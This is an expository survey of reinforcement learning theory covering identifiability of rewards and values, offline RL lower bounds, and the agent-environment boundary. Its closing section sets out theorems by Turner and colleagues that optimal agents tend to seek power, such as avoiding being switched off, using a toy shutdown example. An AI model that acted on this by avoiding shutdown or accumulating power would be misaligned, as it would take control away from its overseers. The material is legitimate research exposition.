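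They also argue that the explanation most people would find reasonable is much more complicated, because it has to specify human biases in detail. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planning would need to include the size of such effects. What people consider rational also varies between cultures, and even within one person when somebody rephrases a question.

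Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first half of the argument, although the proof depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the reasonable explanation has a very short program. The second half is a conjecture, which they support with examples rather than a proof because a formal definition of "reasonable" would already solve most of the problem.

#### Replies

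One objection is that people infer each other's preferences every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions and compare their result to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

Another reply is to allow only a few kinds of irrationality. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. This works if the biases the model allows include the ones people have. The softmax rule allows only random mistakes, so an observer who relies on it will treat a person's repeated mistake as evidence of a preference.

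A third approach is to learn the planner from data. A 2019 attempt, which Armstrong and Mindermann describe as a promising first try, started with a nearly rational planner and adjusted it to fit a systematically irrational agent. A planner can also be learned from tasks whose reward is already known, but this assumes that people plan the same way in tasks whose reward has to be inferred.

Others have suggested that apparent mistakes may be the best use of limited thinking time in the environments where humans evolved. If so, we could derive the planner from theory. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this seems extremely difficult in practice and assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

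Assumptions about planning alone do not exclude every strange explanation. Assuming that the person is at least roughly rational excludes the planner that chooses the worst policy. But it does not exclude the last explanation in the table, because someone who gets a reward of 1 for each action they actually take is acting optimally. To exclude that explanation, we also have to assume something about rewards, for example that people care about outcomes such as an unbroken vase and not about turning left at a particular spot.

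## Pairs of environments with identical feature data, 2018 to 2026

A learner that sees rewards and features but not states usually approximates the values by choosing weights that minimise some measure of error. For some measures, the data determine neither the size of the error nor the best weights. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto showed this in the 2018 edition of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. Their Example 11.4 is a pair of small processes in which the agent has no choices to make.

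### Two processes, one stream of data

The first process has two states. State 1 always gives a reward of 0 and leads to state 2. From state 2, the process either receives a reward of 1 and returns to state 1, or receives a reward of −1 and stays in state 2, with equal probability.

The second process has three states. State 1 pays 0 and leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. State 2 always pays 1 and returns to state 1. State 3 always pays −1 and leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. Hutter, Yang-Zhao and Majeed (2019), in *Conditions on Features for Temporal Difference-Like Methods to Converge*, write out the two transition matrices:

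$$T_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the long run, the first process spends 1/3 of its time in state 1 and 2/3 in state 2. The second spends 1/3 in each of its three states. These are the stationary distributions, which a further step leaves unchanged. For example, state 2 of the second process receives half the share of state 1 and half the share of state 3, which is again 1/3.

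Suppose the feature map shows state 1 as red and every other state as blue. In the second process, each move to a blue state picks state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, and the learner can't tell which until it sees the next reward. So whatever the learner has seen so far, the current blue state is equally likely to be state 2 or state 3. With probability 0.5 the next reward is 1 and the next state is red, and with probability 0.5 the next reward is −1 and the next state is blue. A blue state in the first process has the same probabilities. Therefore, if both processes start in state 1, or in their stationary distributions, every sequence of features and rewards has the same probability in both. For example, a run of exactly $k$ blues between two reds has probability $2^{-k}$.

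As in the 10-or-0 example, the two processes differ only in whether the coin toss is part of the reward or the hidden state. The second process is also weakly but not strongly lumpable, because state 2 always leads to red and state 3 never does.

### Which errors can a learner measure?

Let the approximate value be $w_1$ for red and $w_2$ for blue. An approximation $\hat V$ rarely satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, and the Bellman error measures by how much it fails:

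$$\mathrm{BE}(w) = \sum_s \mu(s)\,\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[r + \gamma \hat V(s') \mid s\bigr] - \hat V(s)\Bigr)^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the stationary distribution. If both weights are 0, only the average rewards remain. In the first process these are 0 in both states, so the Bellman error is 0. In the second they are 0, 1 and −1, so it is $(0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3$. No algorithm can compute the Bellman error from the data, because the data are the same and the answers differ.

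The best weights differ as well. In the first process, zero weights are exactly right. In the second, the Bellman error is

$$\tfrac13\Bigl[(\gamma w_2 - w_1)^2 + (1 + \gamma w_1 - w_2)^2 + \bigl(1 + (1-\gamma) w_2\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

and setting its derivatives to zero gives

$$w_1 = \frac{-\gamma}{1+\gamma+\gamma^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2(1+\gamma+\gamma^2)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best weights are −0.33 and 0.17, which reduce the Bellman error from 0.67 to 0.52. State 1 has its own weight and a true value of 0, but the best weights give it a value of −0.33. This lower value offsets part of the reward of 1 for moving to state 1, which reduces the error in state 2.

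#### Why the value error is different

The value error is the average squared difference between the approximate and true values. The true values are 0 and 0 in the first process, and 0, 1 and −1 in the second, for every discount factor. The value errors are therefore

$$\mathrm{VE}_1(w) = \tfrac13 w_1^2 + \tfrac23 w_2^2, \qquad \mathrm{VE}_2(w) = \tfrac13 w_1^2 + \tfrac23 w_2^2 + \tfrac23.$$

A learner cannot tell which of these is its value error, so the value error is not learnable. The weights that minimise it are learnable, because zero weights minimise both errors.

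The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation*, which use the word "identifiable" for this, give the general reason. Let $G$ be the return that actually follows a visit to state $S$. The return error is the average squared difference between $\hat V(S)$ and $G$, and a learner can measure it because it sees the rewards. It splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{RE}(w) = \mathrm{VE}(w) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(G - V(S))^2\bigr].$$

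The last term is the chance variation of the returns around the true values. The weights do not affect it, so the weights that minimise the return error also minimise the value error. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and zero weights, the return error is 3.51 in both processes. All of it is chance variation in the first process, while in the second 0.67 is value error and 2.84 is chance variation. The argument holds only if the returns come from the policy whose values the learner wants, or are corrected for the difference between policies.

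The Bellman error has no such constant. When states share a feature, we can split it into the squared average error of each group and the spread of the errors within the group. The learner can measure the group averages. In the second process the spread contributes

$$\tfrac16\bigl(2 + \gamma(w_1 - w_2)\bigr)^2,$$

which depends on the weights because states 2 and 3 lead to different places, where the approximation gives different values. At zero weights this term is the whole 2/3.

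The projected Bellman error keeps the group averages and leaves out the spread. It is learnable, and zero weights minimise it in both processes. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is meant to find this minimum. It moves each estimate towards the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

#### A visible state with the wrong value

Minimising the Bellman error can produce wrong values even for states that the learner can identify exactly. In an example the slides credit to Dayan (1992), each episode starts in A and moves to B or C with equal probability. The reward is then 1 from B or 0 from C, and the episode ends. Without discounting, the values are 1/2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and their Bellman error is zero.

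Suppose instead that A is two states with the same feature, one of which always leads to B and the other to C. If episodes start in either with equal probability, the data do not change, but the values that minimise the Bellman error become 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4 for A, B and C. These values spread the prediction error over two steps instead of leaving it all at the first.

A learner that knows the states can avoid this by drawing two independent next states from the same state, one for each factor of the squared average, for example by rewinding a simulator. With only feature data, the learner can't be sure of doing this, because two visits to A may be to different states. According to the slides, the residual-gradient algorithm, which tries to minimise the Bellman error directly, finds the values 3/4 and 1/4 even when A is a single state. With one draw per visit, it treats every random outcome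 as if it came from a separate hidden state.

### When projected methods find the right weights

Hutter and colleagues asked which features are safe for a large class of methods, which they call natural algorithms. Each method has averaging functions $\psi_1, \ldots, \psi_n$ and looks for weights that make the Bellman error average to zero under each of them. This gives linear equations $Kw = b$ with

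$$K_{ij} = \sum_s \mu(s)\,\psi_i(s)\Bigl[x_j(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s)\,x_j(s')\Bigr], \qquad b_i = \sum_s \mu(s)\,\psi_i(s)\,R(s).$$

For a continuous state, integrals replace the sums. Basic TD uses the features as the averaging functions. Other averaging functions give other algorithms, including the residual gradient.

In their theorem, "converge" has the unusual meaning of reaching weights $w^*$ that represent the true values exactly, so an algorithm that settles on other weights has not converged. They assume that such weights exist. The three-state process above motivates the theorem but does not satisfy this assumption, because states 2 and 3 have values 1 and −1 but share a weight.

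#### Flat extrema

The theorem concerns the weighted sums of the features. A sum has flat extrema if it takes its largest value on a set of states with positive probability under $\mu$, and likewise its smallest value. The theorem states that natural algorithms converge if and only if every weighted sum of the features, other than zero, has flat extrema. The proof looks for environments with different values but the same $K$ and $b$:

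1. Suppose $Kv = 0$ for some vector $v$ other than zero. Then $w^* + v$ solves the equations as well as $w^*$ does. We can also choose rewards that make $w^* + v$ the correct weights, with the same transitions, and these rewards give the same $b$.
2. Write $g(s) = v \cdot x(s)$, and let $f(s)$ be the average of $g$ at the next state. Then $Kv = 0$ means that, under every averaging function, the average of $g$ equals $\gamma$ times the average of $f$. If we can choose the transitions freely, $f$ can be any function that stays between the smallest and largest values of $g$.
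3. The obvious candidate, $f = g/\gamma$, is too large near a positive peak of $g$. Cut off the top and spread what was removed over the other states. If the peak is not flat, the part to remove has both a small height and a small probability when $\gamma$ is close to 1, so there is room for it elsewhere. The same works for a negative minimum.
4. If the peak is flat, an algorithm can average over the peak alone. The condition then requires the largest value of $g$ to equal $\gamma$ times an average of $f$, which is impossible when that value is positive, because $f$ is never larger than $g$'s peak.

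Merging states satisfies the condition because every weighted sum is constant on each group, and so reaches its largest value on a whole group. For TD, we can also argue directly. If $Kv = 0$, each entry of $v$ is $\gamma$ times an average of the entries. The largest absolute value among the entries is then at most $\gamma$ times itself, so it must be 0. The argument holds for any transitions and any data that include every group.

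Most other features of a continuous state fail the condition. A car's position on a road, for example, is largest only at the end of the road, a single point with probability zero. Speed and most polynomials fail for the same reason. Piecewise-linear features with plateaus can satisfy the condition, and Hutter and colleagues describe algorithms for them that average over the plateaus and discard all other data.

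#### Limits of the theorem

The construction needs a discount factor close to 1. It also allows any choice of transitions and doesn't ensure that $\mu$ remains their stationary distribution, so it applies to data whose distribution need not match the policy's own. When the data come from the policy itself and no feature is redundant, TD has a unique solution, even if the features have sharp peaks.

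For a particular algorithm, flat extrema are not sufficient either. Suppose two states have the single features 1 and 2, both lead to the second state, and one third of the data come from the first state. With two states, every extreme is flat. But with $\gamma = 0.9$,

$$K = \tfrac13 \times 1 \times (1 - 1.8) + \tfrac23 \times 2 \times (2 - 1.8) = 0.$$

The true weight is 5 if the rewards are −4 and 1, and −5 if they are 4 and −1. In both cases $b = 0$, and the TD equation is $0 \times w = 0$. A second theorem in the same paper accounts for this by requiring the averaging functions to put enough weight on the extremes. TD's average here is 1.8, only $\gamma$ times the largest feature, which is not enough to rule out a second solution.

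Anyone can tell these two environments apart by looking at the rewards. The ambiguity arises because the algorithm reduces the data to $K$ and $b$, which discards the difference. In the red-and-blue pair, by contrast, both environments produce the same data.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner gets a fixed set of records and cannot try actions itself. Each record is usually a single transition, which consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Theorists ask how many transitions are enough when there are very many states, and they usually make two assumptions.

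The first assumption, realisability, is that the learner's list of candidate value functions includes the right one. The second concerns coverage. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the data with state $s$ and action $a$, and let $\nu(s,a)$ be the probability with which some policy produces that pair at some step. The concentrability coefficient $C$ is the largest possible ratio $\nu(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$. If $C = 16$, a pair that some policy produces with probability 16% at some step makes up at least 1% of the data.

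With finitely many states and a finite $C$, unlimited data determine everything the learner needs. Weaker kinds of coverage do not guarantee this. The slides give an example with two states, whose features are 1 and 2. The first state has reward 0 and leads to the second. If $\gamma = 0.5$ and the data come only from the first state, its Bellman equation is $w = 0 + 0.5 \times 2w$, which holds for every $w$. The data cover the feature but not the second state, so that state's reward remains unknown.

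With good coverage, then, the problem is too little data rather than the wrong kind of data. These two problems can be hard to tell apart in practice when the state space is huge. If 10,000 transitions start from states drawn uniformly at random from 10 billion, the chance that any state comes up twice is about 0.5%, so the learner will almost certainly have no two visits to the same state to compare.

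#### States that no policy can reach

In 2019 Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang conjectured that realisability and concentrability together are not enough for efficient learning. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). For any $S \ge 9$, they construct a family of environments with at most $S$ states, two actions and a concentrability coefficient $C \le 16$. The learner has only two candidate value functions, and the value function of every policy is one of them. Any algorithm that uses fewer than a constant times $S^{1/3}$ transitions performs badly in at least one of these environments, with a loss proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Since $S$ can grow while everything else stays fixed, no sample size works for all such families.

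The construction relies on what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. The dataset includes states that no policy can reach in the actual environment, but that some policy can reach in another environment of the family. These data create false correlations between reachable and unreachable states, and the learner does not know which states are reachable.

Real data come from somebody's policy, so they contain no unreachable states. The second theorem of Foster and colleagues addresses this by using data from a mixture of policies and steps. These data contain many states that are reachable but very unlikely at most steps. The number of transitions required is then at least a constant times the smallest of $S^{1/3}/(\log S)^2$, $2^{C/32}$ and $2^{1/(1-\gamma)}$. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this construction still shows the learner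 only the first two steps of each episode.

#### Merging by necessity

Jia and colleagues study how to estimate a given policy's return over $H$ steps. If every candidate value function gives two states the same values, the candidates do not help the learner tell them apart. The data do not help either, because each state appears at most once. In the worst case, the learner can do no better than merge the states, and the merged transition probabilities are then averages weighted by the data, as in an approximately merged MDP.

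Merging states can make coverage far worse than in the original model. In one example, each step has three states, and the learner merges states 1 and 2.

| State | Action 1 leads to | Action 2 leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 or 3, equally likely |
| 2 | 3 | 2 or 3, equally likely |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

The policy to evaluate always takes action 1, so it is in state 3 from the third step onwards. The policy that produced the data nearly always takes action 2 and takes action 1 with probability $1/H^2$. At the start, half the probability is on state 3 and nearly all the rest on state 1. The original coefficient $C$ is then at most of order $H^3$.

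Let $H = 20$. Action 2 keeps the proportions of states 1 and 2 roughly unchanged, so the merged group is mostly state 1 in the data. Action 1 moves state 1 to state 2, which is in the same group. The merged model therefore gives action 1 at least a 19/22 chance of staying in the group, and predicts that the evaluated policy is still there at step 20 with probability at least 3%. The true probability is zero. The data policy leaves the group about half the time at each step, so only about one episode in a million is still there at step 20, and the learner almost never gets the data it needs to find out the merged model's reward in the group.

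One might reply that the learner should not care, since the real policy never goes there. But Jia and colleagues construct pairs of environments in which the merged model gives the correct value:

1. They put a small positive reward on a late group in one environment and the opposite reward in the other.
2. At each step they add a state that pays 1 and a state that pays −1, and give every original state a small chance of moving to one of them. They adjust these chances so that all states in a group have the same value.
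3. They arrange that the average chances for each group, weighted by the data, are the same in both environments.
4. They replace each state by a large block of different-looking observations, so that the learner hardly ever sees the same one twice.

Single transitions then look the same in both environments, apart from the rewards in the late group. The returns differ because the evaluated policy visits the states within each group in different proportions from those in the data. The number of transitions needed to tell the environments apart grows exponentially with $H$.

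The concentrability coefficient of the merged model, $\bar C$, also gives an upper bound on the number of samples needed. Jia and colleagues adapt an algorithm that Tengyang Xie and Nan Jiang published in 2021. For each pair of candidate value functions, the algorithm merges the states that neither function distinguishes and checks the Bellman equation in the resulting small table. To estimate the return within $\varepsilon$, it needs on the order of $\bar C H^6 \log N/\varepsilon^4$ samples, where $N$ is the number of candidates. The lower bound is of order $\bar C/\varepsilon$. The two bounds differ considerably in $H$ and $\varepsilon$, but both depend on $\bar C$ rather than $C$. Merging can also improve coverage. If all the states at each step form one group, then $\bar C = 1$.

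Stronger assumptions make the problem manageable. Xie and Jiang required that the data policy take every action with some minimum probability, and that no transition make any next state much more likely than it is in the data. Another option is Bellman completeness, which requires that applying the right side of the Bellman equation to any candidate produce another candidate. This assumption is fragile because adding one candidate can break it.

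#### What whole trajectories add

Whole trajectories can reveal differences that don't show up in single transitions. For example, a process might cycle through three states a, b and c, which the observer sees as 0, 1 and 1. Half of the observed 1s are then followed by 0 and half by another 1. Single transitions have the same frequencies in a two-state process that always moves from 0 to 1, and from 1 moves to 0 or stays at 1 with equal probability. Sequences of three observations distinguish the two processes, because only the two-state process can produce three 1s in a row.

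The construction of Jia and colleagues has the same weakness. A learner that sees three successive states and the actions between them can identify the environment. They fix this by replacing each step with $K$ copies. In every copy but the last, action 1 leaves the state unchanged and action 2 draws a new state at random from the data distribution for that step. The data policy picks each action with equal probability, so with $K = 21$, the chance that it never picks action 2 in the first 20 copies is about one in a million. So in nearly every trajectory, the state before each real transition is independent of what came earlier, and the trajectory is no more informative than a collection of separate transitions. The evaluated policy always takes action 1, so its return does not change, and $C$ at most doubles.

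| Result | Task | Data | Coverage | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | Learn a good policy | Transitions, some from unreachable states | $C \le 16$ | Order $S^{1/3}$ |
| Foster and colleagues | Learn a good policy | Transitions from a mixture of policies | $C$ bounded by a chosen number, at least 64 | Polynomial in $S$, or exponential in the bound on $C$ or in $1/(1-\gamma)$ |
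| Jia and colleagues | Evaluate a policy | Transitions from one policy | $C$ of order $H^3$ | Exponential in $H$ |
| Jia and colleagues | Evaluate a policy | Whole trajectories from one policy | $C$ of order $H^3$ | Exponential in $H$ |

All four results describe the worst environment in a family. Few real environments keep redrawing their state at random. Jia and colleagues leave open how much trajectories help in more ordinary environments, and whether their bounds extend from evaluating a policy to learning one.

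### How close can the best estimate come?

So far, some weighted sum of the features has matched the true value function exactly. Usually none does, and the learner can only hope to come close to the best weighted sum. *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* (Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári, 2023) measures how close with the approximation factor, which is the error of the learner's estimate divided by the error of the best weighted sum. The learner has unlimited data, so any factor above 1 comes from missing information or a poor method rather than chance.

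The cycle and the coin-tossing process show why an approximation factor above 1 can be unavoidable. Suppose that leaving a 0 gives a reward of 1, leaving a 1 gives no reward, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The learner receives unlimited single transitions, a third of them starting from a 0. In the coin-tossing process, the features represent the values exactly, as 3.79 for 0 and 3.10 for 1. The best possible error is therefore zero, so an estimator with a finite approximation factor has to return these values. It returns the same values for the cycle because the data are identical. The cycle's true values are 3.69 for the 0 and 2.99 and 3.32 for the two 1s, and the best weights are 3.69 for 0 and 3.15 for 1. The estimator's root-mean-square error is 0.154, compared with 0.136 for the best weights, a factor of 1.14.

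This is consistent with the finding that the best weights for the value error are learnable, because that finding is for a learner that can measure returns, which require whole trajectories.

Amortila and colleagues determine the best achievable factor in several settings, up to constants and for certain parameter ranges. In the table, $K$ is the TD matrix with the features as averaging functions. Its smallest singular value, $\sigma(K)$, is 0 when the TD equation has no unique solution.

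| What the data contain | Factor for the average error over the data | Factor for the error in the worst state |
|---|---|---|
| Every state, and the learner can tell states apart | 1 | 1 |
| Every state, but the learner sees only features | $\alpha$ | Order $1/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Not every state, whether or not the learner can tell them apart | $\alpha$ | $1 + (1+\gamma)/\sigma(K)$ |

The average error is a root mean square, and

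$$\alpha = \sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert \Pi P \rVert}{\sigma}\right)^2}.$$

$\lVert \Pi P \rVert$ is the most that a transition followed by projection onto the features can magnify an error. It can be large when transitions lead to states that are rare in the data. $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of $K$ after rescaling the features to a standard size. If the data come from the policy's own stationary distribution, $\lVert \Pi P \rVert$ is at most 1 and $\sigma$ is at least $1-\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the factor is at most about 9. With other data the factor has no such limit, because $\sigma$ can be arbitrarily close to 0.

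When the data cover every state and the learner can tell the states apart, it can work out the rewards and transition probabilities, compute the true values and choose the weighted sum of features nearest to them, which gives a factor of 1. A learner that sees only features cannot do this, even with full coverage. In that case, the least-squares version of TD, which solves $Kw = b$ directly, is the best possible method for the average error, up to a constant. When some states are already missing from the data, hiding the states does not change these factors, because a missing state's reward and transitions are unknown either way.

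## One agent, several valid environments, 2018 to 2021

Anyone who models a real machine has to make choices like the one in the red-and-blue processes, where a coin toss could belong to the reward or to the hidden state. A modeller can describe a video game by the picture on the screen, by a smaller copy of that picture, or by the computer's whole memory, including the random numbers that will decide later events. All three can correctly describe the same game, played in the same way by the same program. But the optimal values can differ between descriptions, and so can any conclusion based on those values.

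### Moving all the chance to the start

Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, compares partially observed environments and treats the reward as another observation. He calls two environments equivalent if they are indistinguishable under every policy, meaning they have the same predictive state representation. Counterfactual equivalence is stricter because it also requires that several agents subject to the same underlying randomness cannot tell the environments apart by comparing their observations.

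Armstrong's example amounts to a choice between two closed doors. The agent opens one, and the process ends. In the first environment, a separate coin toss for each door decides whether it hides a prize. In the second, a single toss decides which door hides the only prize. The two environments are equivalent for a single agent, because each door hides a prize with probability 1/2 in both. But if two agents enter the same environment and open different doors, the probability that both find a prize is 1/4 in the first environment and zero in the second.

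To define "the same luck", Armstrong settles every chance event in advance. Let $\tau$ be a table that lists the initial state, the next state for every combination of state, action and turn, and the reading for every state and turn, up to turn $m$. Its probability $\mu(\tau)$ is the product of the probabilities of its entries. Two environments are counterfactually equivalent up to turn $m$ if

$$\sum_\tau \mu(\tau) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(h_i \mid \tau, \pi_i)$$

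is the same in both, for every list of policies $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n$ and histories $h_1, \ldots, h_n$ of at most $m$ turns. A list with only one agent gives ordinary equivalence.

The two door environments differ only in what would have happened if the agent had opened the other door. When the agent finds nothing behind the left door, it has certainly missed a prize in the second environment, but has missed one with probability 1/2 in the first. It can never tell from its own records which environment it is in, because it opens only one door.

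Armstrong's main result is that every environment is counterfactually equivalent, for any fixed number of turns, to one in which only the starting state is random. The new environment draws a table $\tau$ with probability $\mu(\tau)$ and keeps it in the hidden state, together with a turn counter. It then looks up each next state and reading in the table. For any given $\tau$, the same actions produce the same readings in both environments, so the sum above has the same value in both.

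The new environment can be enormous. Armstrong's version of the doors has five states and two actions, and his recipe turns it into an environment with 488,281,250 states, although only four tables can occur and eight states would be enough. The choice of deterministic version doesn't matter for learning. A learning process can be defined by giving each initial state a number, such as 1 if both doors hide prizes and 0 otherwise, and following the expected value of this number as the agent sees more. With two coins it starts at 1/4, and finding a prize raises it to 1/2. Armstrong proves that if one deterministic version allows such a learning process, so does every other version that is counterfactually equivalent to it.

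Ordinary equivalence would not be enough for this. The one-coin environment has two initial states, and both would need the number 1/2 to reproduce the rise to 1/2 after a prize behind either door. The expected value would then start at 1/2 rather than 1/4.

Moving the chance changes the optimal value for an agent that knows the state. If a prize is worth 1, an agent that can't see behind the doors gets 1/2 on average in every version, whichever door it opens. Once the state includes what is behind the doors, the optimal policy is to open a door with a prize if there is one. This gets 1 with one coin and 3/4 on average with two coins, because with two coins both doors are empty a quarter of the time.

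### The agent-environment boundary

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that the same thing happens in ordinary practice. Programs that learn to play Atari games usually shrink each screen image before passing it to a neural network. We can count the shrinking as the last step of the environment or the first step of the agent, and the program runs identically either way. But suppose two equally common screens look the same after shrinking, and one leads to a return of 1 and the other to a return of 0. The environment then has two states, with values 1 and 0, if the shrinking belongs to the agent, but only one state, with value 0.5, if the shrinking belongs to the environment.

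The optimal value function, the optimal policy and its return therefore all depend on where one draws the boundary. The Bellman error does too, which Jiang regards as the obvious reason why a learner cannot determine it in Sutton and Barto's Example 11.4. A fixed policy's expected return from the start of the game does not depend on the boundary, because anyone can measure it by running the policy.

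At one extreme, the environment includes every random number it will ever use, so all later transitions are deterministic. Jiang calls this "boundary 0" and credits the construction to Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan in 2000. Every environment therefore has a deterministic description, and some algorithms for deterministic environments avoid difficulties that the usual algorithms face. These algorithms are still not always suitable, because their target under this description is the values of an agent that knows every outcome in advance. A learner that can't see the random numbers usually has no candidate value function close to those values.

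Demonstrations can be useless for the same reason. Jiang describes a task that ends in one of two states, $s_A$ or $s_B$. The last action earns a reward of 1 if it matches the state ($a_A$ in $s_A$ or $a_B$ in $s_B$) and 0 otherwise. The agent's earlier actions determine the probability $p$ of ending in $s_A$, which is always at least 0.5. A learner that can't tell the two states apart should finish with $a_A$ and use its earlier actions to make $p$ as large as possible. An expert that can tell them apart earns 1 whatever $p$ is, so its earlier actions can be arbitrary. If they are, the learner can't learn how to raise $p$ even from unlimited demonstrations.

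### A guarantee of 0.5 or of −0.5

The choice of boundary also affects theorems about learning. Jiang's example is a contextual bandit, an MDP that ends after one step and whose states are called contexts. It has two equally likely contexts and a single action, which gives a reward of 1 in the first context and 0 in the second. The learner's only candidate reward function predicts 0.5 in both contexts. A second description has only one context, and a fair coin decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. The learner cannot tell these descriptions apart, because it treats the two contexts alike.

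A standard theorem bounds the expected reward $v(\hat\pi)$ of the policy that the learner ends up with:

$$v(\hat\pi) \ge v^* - 2\sqrt{C\,(\varepsilon + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}})}.$$

Here $v^*$ is the optimal expected reward, which is 0.5 in both descriptions. $C$ measures coverage. The policy that collected the data must take every action with probability at least $1/C$ in every context, so $C = 1$ when there is only one action. The error $\varepsilon$ is how much worse the learner's choice fits the data distribution than the best candidate, so it is 0 when there is only one candidate. $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the average squared difference between the true reward function and the nearest candidate.

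With one context, the candidate is exactly right, so $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}} = 0$ and the theorem guarantees 0.5. With two contexts, the candidate is off by 0.5 in each, so $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}} = 0.25$ and the guarantee is $0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5$, which adds no information because rewards are never negative. The learner's actual average is 0.5 in both cases, because it has only one action to take. Jiang chose this trivial problem to isolate the inconsistency, and he points out that any bound that penalizes approximation error would give a lower guarantee with two contexts than with one.

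#### A condition that ignores the boundary

Jiang's solution is to restrict how a theorem's assumptions may refer to states and actions. They may use only the values of the candidate functions, averaged over data that the relevant policies naturally produce. The definition of the best achievable reward has to obey the same rule. For bandits, he drops the requirement that the true reward function be among the candidates and requires instead that some candidate $f^*$ meet two conditions:

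1. For every policy that picks the best-looking action according to one of the candidates, the average prediction of $f^*$ equals the average reward.
2. For every candidate $f$, the mean squared error of $f$ exceeds that of $f^*$ by exactly the average squared difference between $f$ and $f^*$.

The guarantee becomes $v(\pi_{f^*}) - 2\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$, where $\pi_{f^*}$ is the policy that picks the action with the highest value under $f^*$. In the example, the constant 0.5 meets both conditions whether there are two contexts or one, so the guarantee is 0.5 in both cases.

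The second condition is necessary because the learner chooses between candidates by squared error. Suppose that the reward is exactly 0.5 in both contexts, and that one candidate predicts 1 and 0 while the other predicts 0.6 in both. The first candidate has the correct average but a squared error of 0.25, so even with unlimited data the learner picks the second, which has the wrong average but an error of only 0.01.

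Jiang extends the approach to fitted Q-iteration, which learns values over many steps by a series of regressions. For each regression, some candidate must meet conditions like the two above. This requirement replaces the usual assumption of Bellman completeness.

The new guarantee compares the learner with $\pi_{f^*}$ rather than with an optimal policy, because the optimal policy depends on the boundary. Jiang concedes that his rule is not fully rigorous. It has to exclude workarounds, such as a function that is 1 in the first context and 0 in the second, which would bring back the average reward of a single context. He proves that the new guarantee is at least as good as the standard one if $\varepsilon$ is at most half of $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ and some candidate meets the conditions. He leaves open how the two guarantees compare when no candidate meets them.

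Checking the conditions takes a lot of work because they cover every candidate and every relevant policy, but each condition is about averages, so it can be tested with data. The classical assumption is harder to test. If there are so many contexts that none appears twice in the data, no test can determine whether each reward is a coin toss or a fixed property of its context, so nobody can verify that the constant 0.5 is the true reward function.

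### Does power depend on the choice of states?

Some AI safety researchers expect agents with very different goals to seek power, for instance by avoiding being switched off, because power helps with most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove theorems about this for MDPs in which the reward depends only on the state. They define the POWER of a state as its average optimal value over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions, without the reward of the state itself and rescaled to stay finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1:

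$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\bigr].$$

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has POWER 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can move straight to either of two such states has POWER 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

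An agent can go left or right. Going left switches it off for good. Going right leads to a hub, and from there to room 1 or room 2, where the agent stays. POWER is 1/2 after going left and 2/3 after going right. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the final state matters far more than the steps on the way. There are three final states, so if we assign any set of distinct rewards to the states in every possible order, being off is best in one third of the cases.

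The theorems generalise this count. Roughly, suppose the long-run outcomes available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, and no third action leads to any of them. Then for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the first action as favour the second. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads only to a "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes open, so most rearrangements favour staying alive.

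Optimal behaviour does not always lead to the state with higher POWER. In one environment that Turner and colleagues describe, the agent can move to a state with POWER 3/4 or to one with POWER 2/3. Moving to the lower-POWER state is optimal with probability 2/3, because the other state is often a detour.

#### The blog that nobody reads

Counts like these depend on the list of states. *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* (Turner, 2021) quotes an example from a commenter called Ofer and tries to answer it. In the example, the agent records each of its actions in a blog that nobody reads, and the modeller includes the blog in the state. No state can then occur twice, except at the very end, and the state graph becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point. Ofer concludes that all states have equal POWER.

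The left-or-right environment illustrates the conditions the argument depends on. The first three rows of the table keep the same physical setup and change only what counts as a state, with a log that records the first two actions. The fourth row merges the two rooms. The last row has five off states instead of one, and the agent can choose among them.

| What counts as a state | POWER after left | POWER after right | Share of reward assignments that favour left |
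|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Position and a log that stops at shutdown | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Position and a log that continues after shutdown | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Position, with both rooms merged | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
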